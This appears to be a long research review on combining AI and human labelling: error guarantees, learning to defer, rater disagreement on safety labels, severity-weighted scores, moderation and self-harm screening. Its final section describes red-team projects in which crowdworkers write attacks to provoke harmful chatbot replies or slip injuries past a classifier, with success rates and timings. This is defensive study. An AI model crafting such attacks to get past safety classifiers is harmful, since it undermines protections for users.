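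The main uncertainty score is 1 minus the average probability that the model gave to each token (a word or piece of a word) as it wrote its answer. HyPAC sets the cut-offs as follows:

1. Run both models on a calibration set of m items, and ask an expert for the true label of each item with probability p.
2. For every pair of cut-offs, estimate the error rate of the resulting labels, counting each error found as 1/p errors.
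3. Add a margin for chance. At 95% confidence, it is 1.645 times the standard deviation of these weighted errors, divided by √m.
4. Choose the cheapest pair whose estimate plus margin is within the target.

When Zeng and colleagues chose cut-offs from the calibration errors alone, without the margin, the final error rate exceeded the target. They claim that adding the margin keeps the true error rate within the target with 95% probability, whatever the data or models.

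They tested the method on five sets of questions with a target of 5%, using small models with four billion parameters. The reference answers in these sets served as both the experts' labels and the true labels. Savings are relative to having experts label everything.

| Benchmark | Accuracy of slower model alone | Average error with HyPAC | Saving with HyPAC | Best saving with one model and experts |
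|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Redux (general knowledge) | 81.6% | 4.09% | 49.4% | 49.0% |
| MATH-500 | 96.0% | 4.00% | 78.5% | 70.9% |
| MATH-L5 (harder maths) | 94.7% | 4.17% | 72.6% | 63.0% |
| Zebra-Logic (puzzles) | 89.0% | 4.48% | 46.1% | 45.4% |
| HumanEval+ (code) | 97.6% | 3.25% | 86.5% | 75.3% |

The headline saving of 78.51% is from MATH-500. The slower model alone gets 96% of those problems right, so it would meet the target without any experts. HyPAC still uses some expert labels because it has to establish this from only 300 calibration problems, which makes the margin nearly two percentage points. On the two benchmarks where the slower model was furthest from the target, the third source of labels added less than one point to the saving.

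The saving also leaves out the calibration labels. With p = 0.9, experts label about 270 of the 300 calibration problems, and the saving applies only to the other 200 problems in the test. Counting all 500 problems reduces the saving to at most 36%. The calibration labels would reduce it much less for a collection of 100,000 items, because the calibration set does not need to grow with the collection.

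Zeng and colleagues measure the saving in tokens, not money. They count an expert's label as 32,768 tokens, the maximum length of a model's answer. At the rates in one of their other experiments, that many tokens would cost 0.2 yuan, or about three US cents. A real expert costs far more, so the percentage saved could be quite different in practice.

The guarantee looks less secure than Zeng and colleagues claim. On MATH-500, a pair of cut-offs can pass only if its estimated error is about 3.2% or lower, but the average error on the test problems was 4.0%. This is another winner's curse, probably made worse by drawing the test problems from the same 500 as the problems used to choose the cut-offs. Zeng and colleagues argue that they can try many pairs without correcting for the chance that a bad one passes by luck. But the procedure in their proof tests the riskiest pairs first and stops at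 the first one to pass, which gives bad pairs many chances to pass. The standard procedure starts with the safest pair and stops at the first failure.

The proof also assumes that the slower model is at least as accurate as the fast one at every level of uncertainty, which may not hold. At Wayfair, the direct version was right and the reasoning version wrong on 9.8% of the photos.

### Error rates and recall at 1% prevalence

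Even a sound guarantee on total error can allow a model to miss every item in a rare class. In the collection of 10,000 messages with 100 harmful ones, a model that labels everything harmless has an error rate of 1%, well within a 5% target. HyPAC would then send no messages to people, and recall would be zero.

The requester could lower the target to 0.1%. That allows at most ten errors in the whole collection, so recall must be at least 0.9. But 270 expert labels can't verify such a low rate. Suppose a model misses 20 harmful messages and makes no other mistakes, for an error rate of 0.2%. The calibration sample has a 58% chance of containing none of these misses. The estimated error is then zero, and so is the margin, because it depends on how much the observed errors vary. HyPAC would therefore approve the model more than half the time, instead of at most 5%.

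The margin fails here because it relies on an approximation for large samples. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge this and test alternatives that are valid for any sample size. The simplest, based on Hoeffding's inequality, always adds 7.9 percentage points with their 300 calibration items, so it could never be used to approve even a 5% target. A bound based on betting strategies worked best of these alternatives.

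A requester who cares about recall should set a limit on missed positives directly. If the combined labels correctly identify 29 out of 29 randomly chosen harmful messages, the requester can claim with 95% confidence that recall is at least 0.9. Finding 29 harmful messages by random sampling takes about 2,900 expert judgements at 1% prevalence.

### Other ways of choosing what to send

Most routers wait until the model has finished answering before deciding whether a person should label the item. *Trace-Aware Routing for Cost-Effective Human–AI Collaborative Labeling* (ICML 2026) describes a router that monitors the AI labeller's reasoning step by step to find the earliest point at which a person should take over. Stopping early saves computation, but stopping too early wastes human effort on items the model would have got right. The router is used for judging the output of generative models,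 for example whether an image matches its prompt. A second model predicts where the AI and human labels will disagree, and the router uses this prediction to stay within a fixed budget for human labelling.

The method improved accuracy over several baselines at the same human labelling budget. But its disagreement score treats the human label as correct, so an item that the model gets right and people usually get wrong would score high. Sending that item to people would make the labels worse.

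*Task Assignment meets Annotator Modeling* (Moriyama, Nakayama and Baba, 2026), a paper from a student workshop of the Association for Computational Linguistics, estimates how accurate each person and each AI model will be on each item. It uses the item's features and a "learning from crowds" model from the same family as Dawid and Skene's. A linear programme then assigns the items within limits such as the maximum workload per person.

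Suppose a person has time to label only one of two items. The AI model has a 90% chance of labelling the first correctly and a 70% chance for the second, while the person has a 95% chance for the first and 90% for the second. Giving the person the first item adds 0.05 correct labels on average, and giving them the second adds 0.20, so the programme assigns them the second. Moriyama and colleagues report accuracy comparable to that of existing methods, so the benefit was that the programme met the limits.

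*PLACO* (2026) chooses which people to ask for labels, assuming that even experts make mistakes. Before anyone answers, it predicts each person's label from the AI model's output and selects a cost-effective group. The paper tests this method on two image collections with real human labels.

### Human and model labels on TikTok

Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, compared human and AI labels as training data for detecting hostility towards immigrants. They collected 277,902 German comments from political parties' TikTok accounts and used an AI model to filter out those unrelated to immigration, which left 25,974. Six crowdworkers labelled 5,000 of these. The researchers used the 3,800 comments with one human label each as training data. For the other 1,200, which had several human labels each, they treated the majority label as the truth.

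They then trained four language models on human labels or on labels from GPT-5.2 and measured F1 for hostile comments:

| Classifier | 3,800 human labels ($316) | 3,800 GPT-5.2 labels ($4) | 24,774 GPT-5.2 labels ($28) |
|---|---|---|---|
| german-bert | 0.603 | 0.609 | 0.560 |
| ModernGBERT | 0.573 | 0.635 | 0.656 |
| gbert-base | 0.599 | 0.610 | 0.638 |
| xlm-r-base | 0.594 | 0.596 | 0.621 |

GPT-5.2 did at least as well as the crowdworkers with the same number of labels. With the larger set, it did better on three of the four classifiers at less than a tenth of the cost. Filtering added $6. Qwen3.5, an open model, did slightly worse than the crowdworkers on three classifiers with 3,800 labels, but better on all four with the larger set.

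This is good evidence about training a classifier, but weaker evidence that GPT-5.2 can replace people when the labels themselves are the goal, because the crowdworkers confirmed only 61% of the comments it had labelled hostile. The true labels were also uncertain, since agreement between crowdworkers was only moderate, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.43 to 0.49, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. An independent expert who relabelled 120 comments agreed with the crowdworkers' majority label on 88% of them.

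The wording of the task greatly affected GPT-5.2's labels. The model flagged 30% of the comments when asked a single question about hostility, but 22% when asked separately whether a comment referred to immigrants or immigration policy and whether it portrayed immigrants negatively. The crowd majority also labelled 22% of the test comments hostile. Hakimi and colleagues split the question because people had also agreed poorly on the single version.

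They also found that active learning had no reliable advantage over choosing comments at random, whether people or AI models supplied the labels. But about a fifth of the filtered comments were hostile, so random samples contained plenty of them. Lewis and Gale's large gains from active learning were on much rarer categories.

Hakimi and colleagues checked the filter by having GPT-5.2 label 500 of the about 252,000 comments that the filter had removed. GPT-5.2 found no hostile comments in this sample, but the full set of removed comments could still include roughly 1,500. By comparison, GPT-5.2 found 5,651 hostile comments among those the filter kept. The researchers acknowledge that a human check would be stronger.

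### Learning to defer

The routers above mostly take the AI labeller as given. Learning to defer trains the model and the routing rule together, so the model can concentrate on the items it will keep. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, give the standard aim, which is to minimise the average of

g × (1 if the model is wrong) + (1 − g) × (1 if the person is wrong)

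where g is the probability that the model keeps the item. For a fixed model and person, the best rule is to send each item to whichever is more likely to be right.

Training this way requires examples with both a human answer and the true label. In *TRACER*, Rida (2026) points out that the learning-to-defer methods he reviews assume the true labels are available from the start, although collecting them is often the main bottleneck. A requester could use posteriors from several raters instead, but the system would then learn any mistakes those raters share.

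Charusaie and Samadi (2024), in *A Unifying Post-Processing Framework for Multi-Objective Learn-to-Defer Problems*, extend the idea to several aims at once. Their method first estimates the probability of each label and of the person being right. It then chooses the option with the highest score after charging a price for each limit it has to respect. With accuracy as the aim and a limit on human work, the rule is to send an item when

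P(person is right) − P(model is right) > k

The program sets the threshold k just high enough to keep the share of items sent to people within the limit. If several items fall exactly at k, it picks a fraction of them at random to send. This random choice makes the problem much easier. Charusaie and Samadi prove that finding the best rule without it is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. The same difficulty arises in packing a knapsack, where filling the last bit of space exactly can require trying a huge number of combinations.

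The limits discussed include fairness between groups and a maximum error rate for a particular class. A maximum error rate is useful for rare harms, because limiting errors on harmful messages to 10% is the same as requiring a recall of at least 0.9.

The framework's listed metrics don't include the F-score, which isn't an average over items. But the framework can handle it through the repeated guessing behind the threshold rule, because each guess at the best score gives every item a separate value, as in the table of slang and ordinary messages. The requester only has to include the price on human work in each round. This covers the population F-score, which is close enough to the expected F-score when there are many positives. Charusaie and Samadi's experiments were on fairness limits in two tables of personal data, so the method remains untested for a rare class.

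### Confident and shared mistakes

A router that uses the model's confidence to choose items for human review will miss those the model gets wrong with high confidence. Hakimi and colleagues found that this problem was worse in classifiers trained on AI labels. For classifiers trained on human labels, 2% to 14% of errors had a confidence above 0.90. For those trained on the larger sets of AI labels, the range was 11% to 30% with labels from GPT-5.2 and 21% to 39% with labels from Qwen3.5. People who reviewed only comments with a confidence of 0.90 or lower would miss those errors, even where the classifier made fewer errors overall.

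HyPAC is less vulnerable to a poor confidence score because it sets its cut-offs using true labels. A poor score mainly raises the cost, since HyPAC has to send more items to experts to meet the same target. In one comparison, Zeng and colleagues used a similar method with experts and one model, which they asked to state its confidence in words. On the logic puzzles, the error rate was 0.14%, but labelling cost 22% more than having experts label everything.

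Using a second AI model as a check works only if it makes different mistakes. The two versions at Wayfair were both wrong on 20.9% of the photos, about twice the 9.8% expected if their errors were independent. This isn't surprising, because they are the same model with reasoning switched on or off. But the TikTok study found shared errors across different models too. For comments about border control, the share flagged as hostile was 45 to 63 percentage points higher for all four combinations of model and prompt than for people. A router based on disagreement between the models would have missed most of these errors.

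The requester should therefore have people check a random sample of the items the router didn't send to them. The requester can also estimate how many positives the router missed by combining this sample with the model's labels through prediction-powered inference.

### Tired reviewers and long queues

Most routing rules assume that a person's accuracy stays the same throughout a session. Zhang and colleagues let it change with the number of items the person has already judged. In one of their examples, a reviewer starts at 90% accuracy, warms up to 100%, then declines towards 70%. After judging 37.5% of the session's items, the reviewer has fallen to 85%. An item on which the model is 88% accurate is worth sending to the reviewer only while their accuracy is above 88%.

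Sending an easy item to a person early also uses up human effort that a harder item may need later, so the program has to plan ahead. Zhang and colleagues train it by reinforcement learning, rewarding correct final labels while keeping the share of human work within set limits. They report higher accuracy than existing methods at every level of human involvement they tested.

The reviewers were simulated, however. The program replaced the true label with a random wrong one at the rate given by the fatigue curve, so the simulated reviewers had no difficult items or shared blind spots. They also never recovered within a session. Evidence from real raters is mixed, as Liao and colleagues' logs of long shifts showed. A requester could test for fatigue by mixing in items with known labels throughout the shift.

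Reviewers can also fall behind. *When to Screen, When to Bypass* (Lin and Zhang, 2026) models a workflow in which AI workers produce outputs, an AI judge screens them and people approve the final version. Rejected outputs are redone. Whether the judge helps depends on which stage is the bottleneck.

Suppose 80% of outputs are good, including those that have been redone. The judge rejects 10% of the good ones and 70% of the bad ones, and people make no mistakes.

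| What limits the work | Approved per hour without the judge | Approved per hour with the judge |
|---|---|---|
| People can review 100 outputs an hour | 80 | 92 |
| AI workers can produce 100 outputs an hour | 80 | 72 |

Screening by the judge saves people from looking at bad outputs, which helps when people are the bottleneck. If the AI workers are the bottleneck instead, the judge's false rejections waste their capacity, and Lin and Zhang show that the organisation should use the judge less even if it is idle. With several kinds of task, a change in the bottleneck can also reverse which kind the judge should screen first.

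Their model maximises the number of finished tasks, and a person sees every output before the task is finished. In a labelling project, most items never reach a person, so the queue could move quickly while recall remained poor. But the model shows why a fixed cut-off for sending items to people can fail when the workload changes. As the queue grows, the requester can raise the minimum gain required for human review, so that reviewers spend their time on the items where they help most. More errors will then remain in the items they don't see, so the random checks of those items should continue even when reviewers are busy.

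## Labelling data for safety

Whether a message is "harmful" or violates a platform's policy is often a matter of judgement, whereas a requester can look up which of two films came out first. This casts doubt on two assumptions of the earlier methods: that every item has one true label, and that the F-score weights mistakes as the requester would.

The evidence for using these methods on safety labels is uneven. Researchers have measured how much safety raters disagree, and companies have published results from their own sampling and labelling systems. But the case for choosing safety items by their expected effect on an F-score rests on mathematics rather than experiments. Zheng and colleagues tested QASCA on products, films, tweets and logos, and none of the safety systems described below chooses items this way.

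### How much safety raters disagree

*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) reports safety judgements from 123 people in the United States, who all rated the same 350 conversations. In each conversation, someone had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. The raters answered 16 safety questions about the chatbot's last reply, and a single "yes" counted as "unsafe". After the researchers removed 19 raters for poor work, 33% of the verdicts were "unsafe", just over 60% were "safe" and 6% were "unsure".

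Trust and safety experts also judged every conversation and disagreed with the crowd's majority on 34%. Only the experts considered the conversation unsafe in 30% of cases, and only the crowd did in 4%. More than 100 people had judged each conversation, so buying more crowd answers would hardly change the result.

The researchers aimed for a sample that was about half unsafe. If the experts' rulings split evenly, the crowd's majority vote finds only 40% of the conversations that experts call unsafe, with a precision of 83%. F1 is then 0.54, and it would be the same if we scored the experts against the crowd.

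### Error, unclear rules and different values

*A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* (2024) uses the term "task indeterminacy" for cases where some items have more than one correct answer. Differences between raters may then be useful information or simply error. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, distinguish three causes of disagreement, each with its own remedy:

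- Raters misunderstand the task or carry it out badly, so the requester needs better training and quality control.
- The policy is ambiguous, so the requester needs to clarify it.
- Raters have different values, so the requester has to decide how to take account of them.

The researchers looked for all three in the DICES conversations. A program learned a short set of rules for each rater that predicted which replies the rater would call unsafe. The researchers then compared these rules with those learned from the experts' rulings.

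Some raters mistakenly called a reply unsafe because the user behaved badly, although the task was to judge only the chatbot. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing, or asked a friendly question about a harmful topic. The experts considered such replies safe, but the policy didn't clearly cover them. Ratings also differed between groups. When a user claimed that the Earth was flat, the chatbot answered kindly and moved on to Mount Everest. Millennial raters tended to call this unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it.

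The rules can show what a rater reacts to but not why, so the researchers had to decide which cause explained each pattern. They acknowledge that ambiguity and values are often hard to distinguish. They validated mostly on AI labellers, whose labels the rules reproduced 71% to 83% of the time. Because there were only 350 conversations, some rules for human raters may fit a handful of cases by chance.

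Even expert labellers disagree. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 AI responses to invented mental health messages. They scored eight qualities from 1 to 5, after a 90-minute session to agree on how to use the scale. Only about 27% of the variation in scores reflected differences between the responses. The rest came from differences between the psychiatrists and from measurement error.

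That figure may exaggerate the problem, because it falls when the responses are similar in quality, even if the raters differ only slightly. On average, scores differed from the mean by about half a point. Disagreement was slightly greater for responses that risked reinforcing hallucinations (0.602 points) or supporting suicidal thoughts (0.598) than for those about ADHD (0.461).

The psychiatrists used different standards, however, when scoring whether a response made the AI's limits clear. One gave a high score only if the response explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional, and gave 92% of the responses a 2. Another was satisfied if the response suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. Jafari and colleagues call this an irreducible conflict of values. A clearer instruction could probably have made the scores agree, but someone would still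 have had to choose which standard to use.

Quality checks meant to remove careless raters can also remove strict ones. The raters Aroyo and colleagues removed included those who gave every conversation the same label. That is a sensible way to catch people who aren't reading, but a rule that also covered raters who gave nearly every conversation the same label would have removed the strict psychiatrist.

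The form of the question can also create disagreement. If a careful rater wrongly answers "yes" to 2% of questions, and the errors are independent, the rater will give at least one wrong "yes" on 28% of harmless conversations when each has 16 questions. A rater who thinks both "harmful" and "harmless" are reasonable still has to pick one. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) prove in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* that the requester can't work out from these forced choices how many raters would have accepted both answers, even if nobody makes a mistake.

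They recommend adding a "maybe" option for such raters. In their simulations of choosing an AI labeller, one rating per item with this option was as useful as three without it. If that holds for real raters, adding the option would save more labelling effort than most of the assignment rules discussed so far.

A requester could separate the causes of disagreement between raters by running a small test before spending the main budget. Raters who contradict their own earlier answers are probably making errors. If different raters agree more under a clearer rule, the old rule was ambiguous. Disagreement that remains after both checks is more likely to reflect values, and more judgements will only measure it more precisely.

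### Majority, expert ruling or share of people who object

The requester has to decide what a correct label means before calculating a posterior probability. Suppose ten raters judge a message and four of them call it harmful. The same answers lead to very different probabilities:

| What makes the message positive | Probability that it is positive |
|---|---|
| It has one true label, and each rater is right 80% of the time | 0.7% |
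| Most people would call it harmful | 27% |
| At least 30% of people would call it harmful | 79% |
| An expert would rule it harmful | Unknown without earlier expert rulings |

The first row assumes a prevalence of 10%. Assuming 50% instead would raise the result only to 6%. The next two rows assume, as Chen and colleagues' model does, that every share of objectors is equally likely beforehand.

The usual calculation treats a minority's objections as mistakes. If 20 out of 50 raters objected to a message, it would put the chance that the message is harmful at about one in nine million, and QASCA would have almost no reason to ask another rater. The calculation is right when the question has one correct answer, such as which number appears in a blurred image, but not when 40% of people really do find the message threatening.

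If the target is the majority label, the requester should buy more answers while the share of objectors is close to 50%, and can stop once it is clearly on one side. Dissent then has no effect on the label. Expectation-maximisation (EM) also gives less weight to the dissenters' future answers, even if they recognised a slur that most others missed.

For most demographic groups, Oesterling and colleagues found rules identifying replies that the group considered unsafe but the overall majority considered safe. They propose adding these rules to the majority's. This protects minority views but can only increase the number of items flagged. With enough groups, false alarms would accumulate as they do over 16 questions.

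If the true label is an expert's ruling, crowd answers are only evidence of what the expert would say. The requester has to estimate the crowd's error rates from items that experts have also judged. In DICES, assuming the experts' rulings split evenly between safe and unsafe, experts would rule that 39% of the conversations most raters called safe are unsafe. If the requester knew only the majority's verdict on each conversation, the threshold rule for F1 would return every conversation and score 0.67. Returning only those with an "unsafe" majority would score 0.54.

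The number of objectors would be more informative than the majority's verdict, but an expert's judgement is often the most valuable label to collect. The requester must also specify which expert or written policy determines the correct label, because if the three psychiatrists took turns ruling, it would depend on who was on duty.

When the goal is to estimate the share of people who object to an item, more answers make that estimate more precise instead of pushing a probability towards 0 or 1. If 40% of people object, ten answers give a standard error of 15 percentage points, and 100 answers give five. A requester who acts on items above a cut-off share should spend most of the budget on items near that cut-off. Guerdan and colleagues point out that the cut-off is a policy choice. In their simulation, using one rating per item instead of the whole population's ratings changed the decision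 for 30% of items.

They also show how forced choices can affect the cut-off. In Civil Comments, a public collection of online comments, the answers "not toxic" and "hard to say" can't be told apart. Suppose 40% of the people who gave one of those answers would also have accepted "toxic". If 17% of people called a comment toxic, about half would then accept that label. A requester who wants to act when half of people would accept the label should therefore set the cut-off on the recorded answers at 17%, not 50%.

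The F-score can also use the share of raters who chose "positive" directly, without a cut-off that turns each share into a yes or no. In *Underperformance or Pluralism*, Bulla, Mongiovì and Gangemi (2025) calculate F1 for each rater by comparing their labels with the average of everyone else's. If 40% of the other raters chose "positive", a rater's "positive" label counts as 0.4 of a true positive. They tested this on artificial data and on judgements of moral values, but not on safety labels.

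Without Bulla and colleagues' adjustment for chance agreement, this score has the same formula as F-score*, with shares in place of posteriors. The threshold rule therefore still works, and the requester returns every message to which at least a share αλ* of people object. This avoids the need for one true label, but the choice of raters matters more. A share has meaning only for a defined population, so the requester has to sample people from that population rather than use whoever is available, as QASCA does.

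### Adding severity to the F-score

The F-score counts every missed positive equally, so missing a credible death threat lowers the score as much as missing a mild insult. A requester can correct this by giving each positive a severity s. The following derivation is our own, and nobody has tested it in a labelling system.

In the original F-score, the denominator is equal to true positives + α × false alarms + (1 − α) × misses. We let a positive of severity s count as s ordinary positives, whether the requester finds or misses it, and keep each false alarm at 1:

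weighted F = severity found / (severity found + α × false alarms + (1 − α) × severity missed)

Returning an item with posterior p adds sp to the expected numerator. It adds sp + α(1 − p) to the denominator and removes (1 − α)sp, because the item is no longer a possible miss. The net addition to the denominator is α(sp + 1 − p). As before, the item belongs on the list if the ratio of the two additions is at least the best attainable score, λ:

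sp / (α(sp + 1 − p)) ≥ λ

Rearranging gives the cut-off as odds:

p/(1 − p) ≥ αλ / (s(1 − αλ))

With αλ = 0.35, the cut-off is 0.35 for an ordinary item, about 0.05 at a severity of 10, and about 0.005 at 100.

In the six-message example, suppose the message at 0.1 would be ten times as serious as the others if it were harmful. With α = 0.5, the best list then contains the messages at 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1. Its weighted score happens to be 0.714, the same as the best score when all the messages were equally serious. The message at 0.35 stays off the list, although it is more than three times as likely to be harmful as the one at 0.1.

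Severity also changes which message to send to a rater. For the 90% rater, the earlier net benefits were 0.50 for the message at 0.35 and 0.25 for the one at 0.6, counting each false alarm as 1. The severe message is already on the list, so a label helps by clearing it if it is harmless. On average, labelling it removes 0.81 false alarms and causes 0.01 severe misses. Each severe miss counts as 18 false alarms, so the net benefit is 0.63. The severe message should therefore go first, at least when the collection is large enough that one answer doesn't move the cut-off.

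The calculation makes small probabilities matter more. At a severity of 10, the requester has to distinguish a 3% chance of harm from an 8% chance, and there may be very few severe examples to calibrate on. The severity of 10 is also a value judgement, which can't be derived from the formula.

Items can also be weighted by the number of people who see them, as Dobi and colleagues do when measuring prevalence at Pinterest. But if the harm from wrongly removing an item is also proportional to its views, the views cancel out and the cut-off stays the same.

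### Recall floors and explicit costs

The F-score ignores true negatives, even with severity weights. Seven false alarms lower F1 by the same amount whether there are 44 harmless messages or 4,400, although the senders' risk of a wrongful flag is 100 times higher with 44.

A requester could instead set a cost for each kind of error, or require a minimum recall and minimise false alarms subject to it. The collection used earlier to show miscalibration also shows the difference. It has 100 messages with a posterior of 0.9, 100 with 0.3 and 9,800 with 0.01, so about 218 are harmful.

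| Rule | Messages returned | Recall | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest F1 | 200 | 55% | 80 |
| A miss costs 20 false alarms | 200 | 55% | 80 |
| Recall of at least 90% | 7,820 | 90% | 7,624 |

At the margin, meeting the recall floor adds 99 false alarms for each extra harmful message caught. A requester who chose "90% recall" because it sounded responsible may not have intended that trade-off. One who instead judged a miss to be as bad as 20 false alarms may be surprised that this leaves almost half the harmful messages in place. Both figures are worth calculating before choosing either rule.

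When meeting a recall floor would mean returning thousands of doubtful messages, the usual remedy is to gather better information about those messages instead. The requester should also set a separate floor for each severe category, because overall recall can be high even when every case in a rare category is missed. Proving that the floor holds may not be feasible. At a prevalence of 0.017%, finding the 29 positives needed to support a claim of 90% recall would require labelling about 170,000 randomly sampled messages.

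The earlier argument for the F-score still holds when people can't agree on how bad it is to miss a death threat, or when easy harmless items would dominate any measure of accuracy. The F-score seems most suitable for comparing labellers or methods on the same collection. When a label leads directly to removing a message or alerting a clinician, it is easier to justify weighting each type of error explicitly and requiring a minimum recall for the worst harms.

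### OpenAI's moderation data

OpenAI's early moderation system used the F-score in this limited way. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes how the company collected labels to train a classifier for sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment. The most severe forms of the first three had their own categories. In a sample of user prompts, only 0.04% involved self-harm and 0.017% involved hateful threats.

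The current classifier scored a large random sample of user traffic. The program then chose some items for labelling at random, some from those with high scores, and some from those with scores closest to 0.5. It also adjusted the mix so that common types of traffic didn't crowd out rarer ones.

In an experiment, this approach found at least ten times as many examples of every category as random sampling did. Hateful threats made up 0.67% of the items it chose, compared with 0.03% under random sampling. With about 2,000 labels per round, that is roughly 13 examples instead of fewer than one. The classifier also improved more in every category over three rounds than it did with random sampling. This is good evidence for mixing sampling methods when training a classifier, but not when labelling a fixed collection.

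Markov and colleagues treated disagreement mainly as a sign of unclear instructions. They held regular sessions on borderline cases, added examples to the guidelines, and found that dividing categories by severity could greatly reduce disagreement. Severity levels can therefore make labels more consistent and also help the requester decide how much weight to give different mistakes.

To check the raters, the company's auditors first measured overall agreement, but this looked high regardless of quality because so many items were harmless. They switched to calculating F1 for each category on a sample of ten items that raters had labelled as undesired and ten to which the classifier gave a probability above 50%. The second group is meant to reveal undesired items that raters missed, but it includes only those that the classifier caught.

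Pinterest's newer system also treats an expert ruling as the truth. Before using an AI labeller for a policy, the company tests it on items that its policy experts have labelled. It then repeats the test on new items, since both the model and the content may change. Dobi and colleagues report that the AI's F1 was within about 0.5% of human reviewers' in these tests. This is the company's own figure, and a close overall match doesn't guarantee a close match on rare, severe violations.

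### Screening for self-harm

Karnam and Joshi (2026), in *Reliable Self-Harm Risk Screening via Adaptive Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, tested a system that refers uncertain cases to a clinician. Each case passes through up to three AI stages, modelled on a front-line worker, a risk specialist and a compliance reviewer. At each stage, a model repeatedly classifies the text as safe, unsafe or in need of escalation until one answer is clearly the most frequent. If the budget for repeats runs out first, or the most frequent answer is "escalate", the case moves to the next stage, or to a clinician after the third.

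They used two sets of labelled text and no patients. These are the results on the first set, which had 161 examples. The counts follow from the published rates and leave out the cases sent to people:

| Method | Safe items wrongly flagged | Unsafe items missed | Cases sent to people | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model, asked once | 7 of 44 | 32 of 113 | 4 | 0.81 |
| Three stages, three votes each | 5 of 44 | 33 of 114 | 3 | 0.81 |
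| Three stages, repeated until clear | 4 of 42 | 32 of 113 | 6 | 0.82 |

The reported 40% fall in the false-alarm rate amounts to three fewer false alarms, and the confidence intervals overlap widely. Compared with three votes, the full method avoided one false alarm and one miss but used 20 to 30 times as many model calls. F1 barely changed because it depends little on the false-alarm rate when most items are positive.

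The misses are more worrying. The system sent six cases to people but labelled 32 unsafe items as safe. Karnam and Joshi say that, with high probability, the algorithm never confidently commits to a wrong label. In their proof, though, the "right" label is the one the model would give most often if asked many times. Asking a model repeatedly can show that it is consistent, but not that it is correct. The method also requires the same confidence for "safe" as for "unsafe", even though they stress that a miss may be fatal. A severity-weighted rule would require much stronger evidence before labelling a case as safe.

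Karnam and Joshi blame poor reference labels for many of the misses, and their second test gives this some support. The researchers labelled all 50 posts in that test unsafe because they came from a suicide support forum, and every version missed the same five. Two of the five writers denied suicidal intent, one asked how to help someone else, and two expressed distress indirectly. "Safe" may have been the correct label for these posts under the clinical criteria in the model's instructions. The missed-case rate therefore partly measures the difference between two definitions of risk, which more model calls cannot resolve.

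### Limiting what raters have to see

Good sampling methods expose raters to more disturbing material. In OpenAI's experiment, about 40% of the items chosen by the mixed method were undesired, compared with 3.4% of random items. Someone labelling 200 items would see about 81 undesired ones instead of seven.

Measuring the share of people who object increases exposure further, because many people have to see each item. In DICES, experts rated the harm as extreme in about 70 conversations, or about a fifth of the total. Each was shown to 123 people, which makes roughly 8,600 exposures. Aroyo and colleagues warned raters on the consent form that the conversations were adversarial. A warning lets people refuse the work, but it doesn't limit how much they see once they accept.

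A requester could build a limit on each rater's exposure to harmful items into the assignment rule. The expected exposure from a batch is the sum of the items' posterior probabilities of being harmful, weighted by severity if some are more upsetting than others. The program can reject any batch that would take a rater over the limit, or it can subtract a penalty for expected exposure from the value of each label and raise the penalty until every rater is within the limit. The penalty works in the same way as a price on human work, but nobody has yet shown how well it protects raters.

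Cuts to labelling should start with items whose labels are already almost certain. In the six-message example, judging the message with a 0.9 probability of being harmful again would add almost nothing to F-score* and would probably expose someone to harmful text. The most valuable message to judge, at 0.35, is also less likely to be harmful. Judging obvious positives again is therefore a poor use of raters, except in the random checks needed to measure errors.

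A limit on how many harmful messages each rater sees per day also affects how many people the project needs. In the collection of 10,000 messages, the second look covered 585 flagged messages, of which 90 were harmful. With a limit of 20, finishing that work in one day takes five people, even if one person could read all 585 messages in that time. The limit should depend on evidence about raters' health, so the requester should set it before calculating the value of any labels.

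## Collecting and labelling red-team data

Red-teaming means trying to make a system fail so that its developers learn about its weaknesses before anyone exploits them. With a chatbot, one person writes messages meant to provoke a harmful reply, and another judges whether the reply is harmful. In this section, an item is an attempt and the model's response, and it is positive if the attempt made the model fail.

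Earlier sections assumed that the requester has a fixed set of items. In red-teaming, people write the items, so the requester must divide the budget between writing attempts and judging the results. Prevalence also depends on the writers, because better writers produce more positives.

### Writing more attempts or judging the ones at hand

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes an early project at the AI company Anthropic in which 324 crowdworkers made 38,961 red-team attempts, each a conversation with a model. Workers could finish at least ten attempts an hour, and each attempt cost $1.50 to $1.90 on Mechanical Turk. Workers rated about 35% of their attempts as successful.

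Suppose an attempt takes six minutes to write and succeeds 35% of the time, and a judgement takes one minute. Judges catch 90% of real failures and wrongly flag 10% of acceptable responses, and their errors are independent. The requester counts a failure as confirmed once it is at least 95% likely to be real. One flag raises the probability from 35% to 83% and a second raises it to 98%, so a new attempt needs two flags.

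| How the requester spends the next hour | Real failures confirmed |
|---|---|
| Second judgement on attempts flagged once | 44.8 |
| Judging attempts that nobody has judged yet | 12.3 |
| Writing and judging new attempts, six minutes each to write | 2.3 |
| Rechecking attempts that one judge cleared | 2.1 |
| Writing and judging new attempts, 20 minutes each to write | 0.8 |

The requester should work through any backlog before paying for new attempts. The choice is closer when only cleared attempts remain. Each has a 6% chance of being a real failure and needs three flags in a row to be confirmed. Rechecking them confirms slightly fewer failures than writing new attempts if each new attempt takes six minutes to write, but more if it takes longer than about seven.

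Red-team examples can take a long time to write. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues at Redwood Research (2022) trained a classifier to detect injuries in short pieces of fiction. Contractors took 20 minutes on average to write an injury that the classifier missed, and 44 minutes after the researchers had trained it on earlier attacks. Software that helped contractors rewrite the text cut these times to 13 and 26 minutes.

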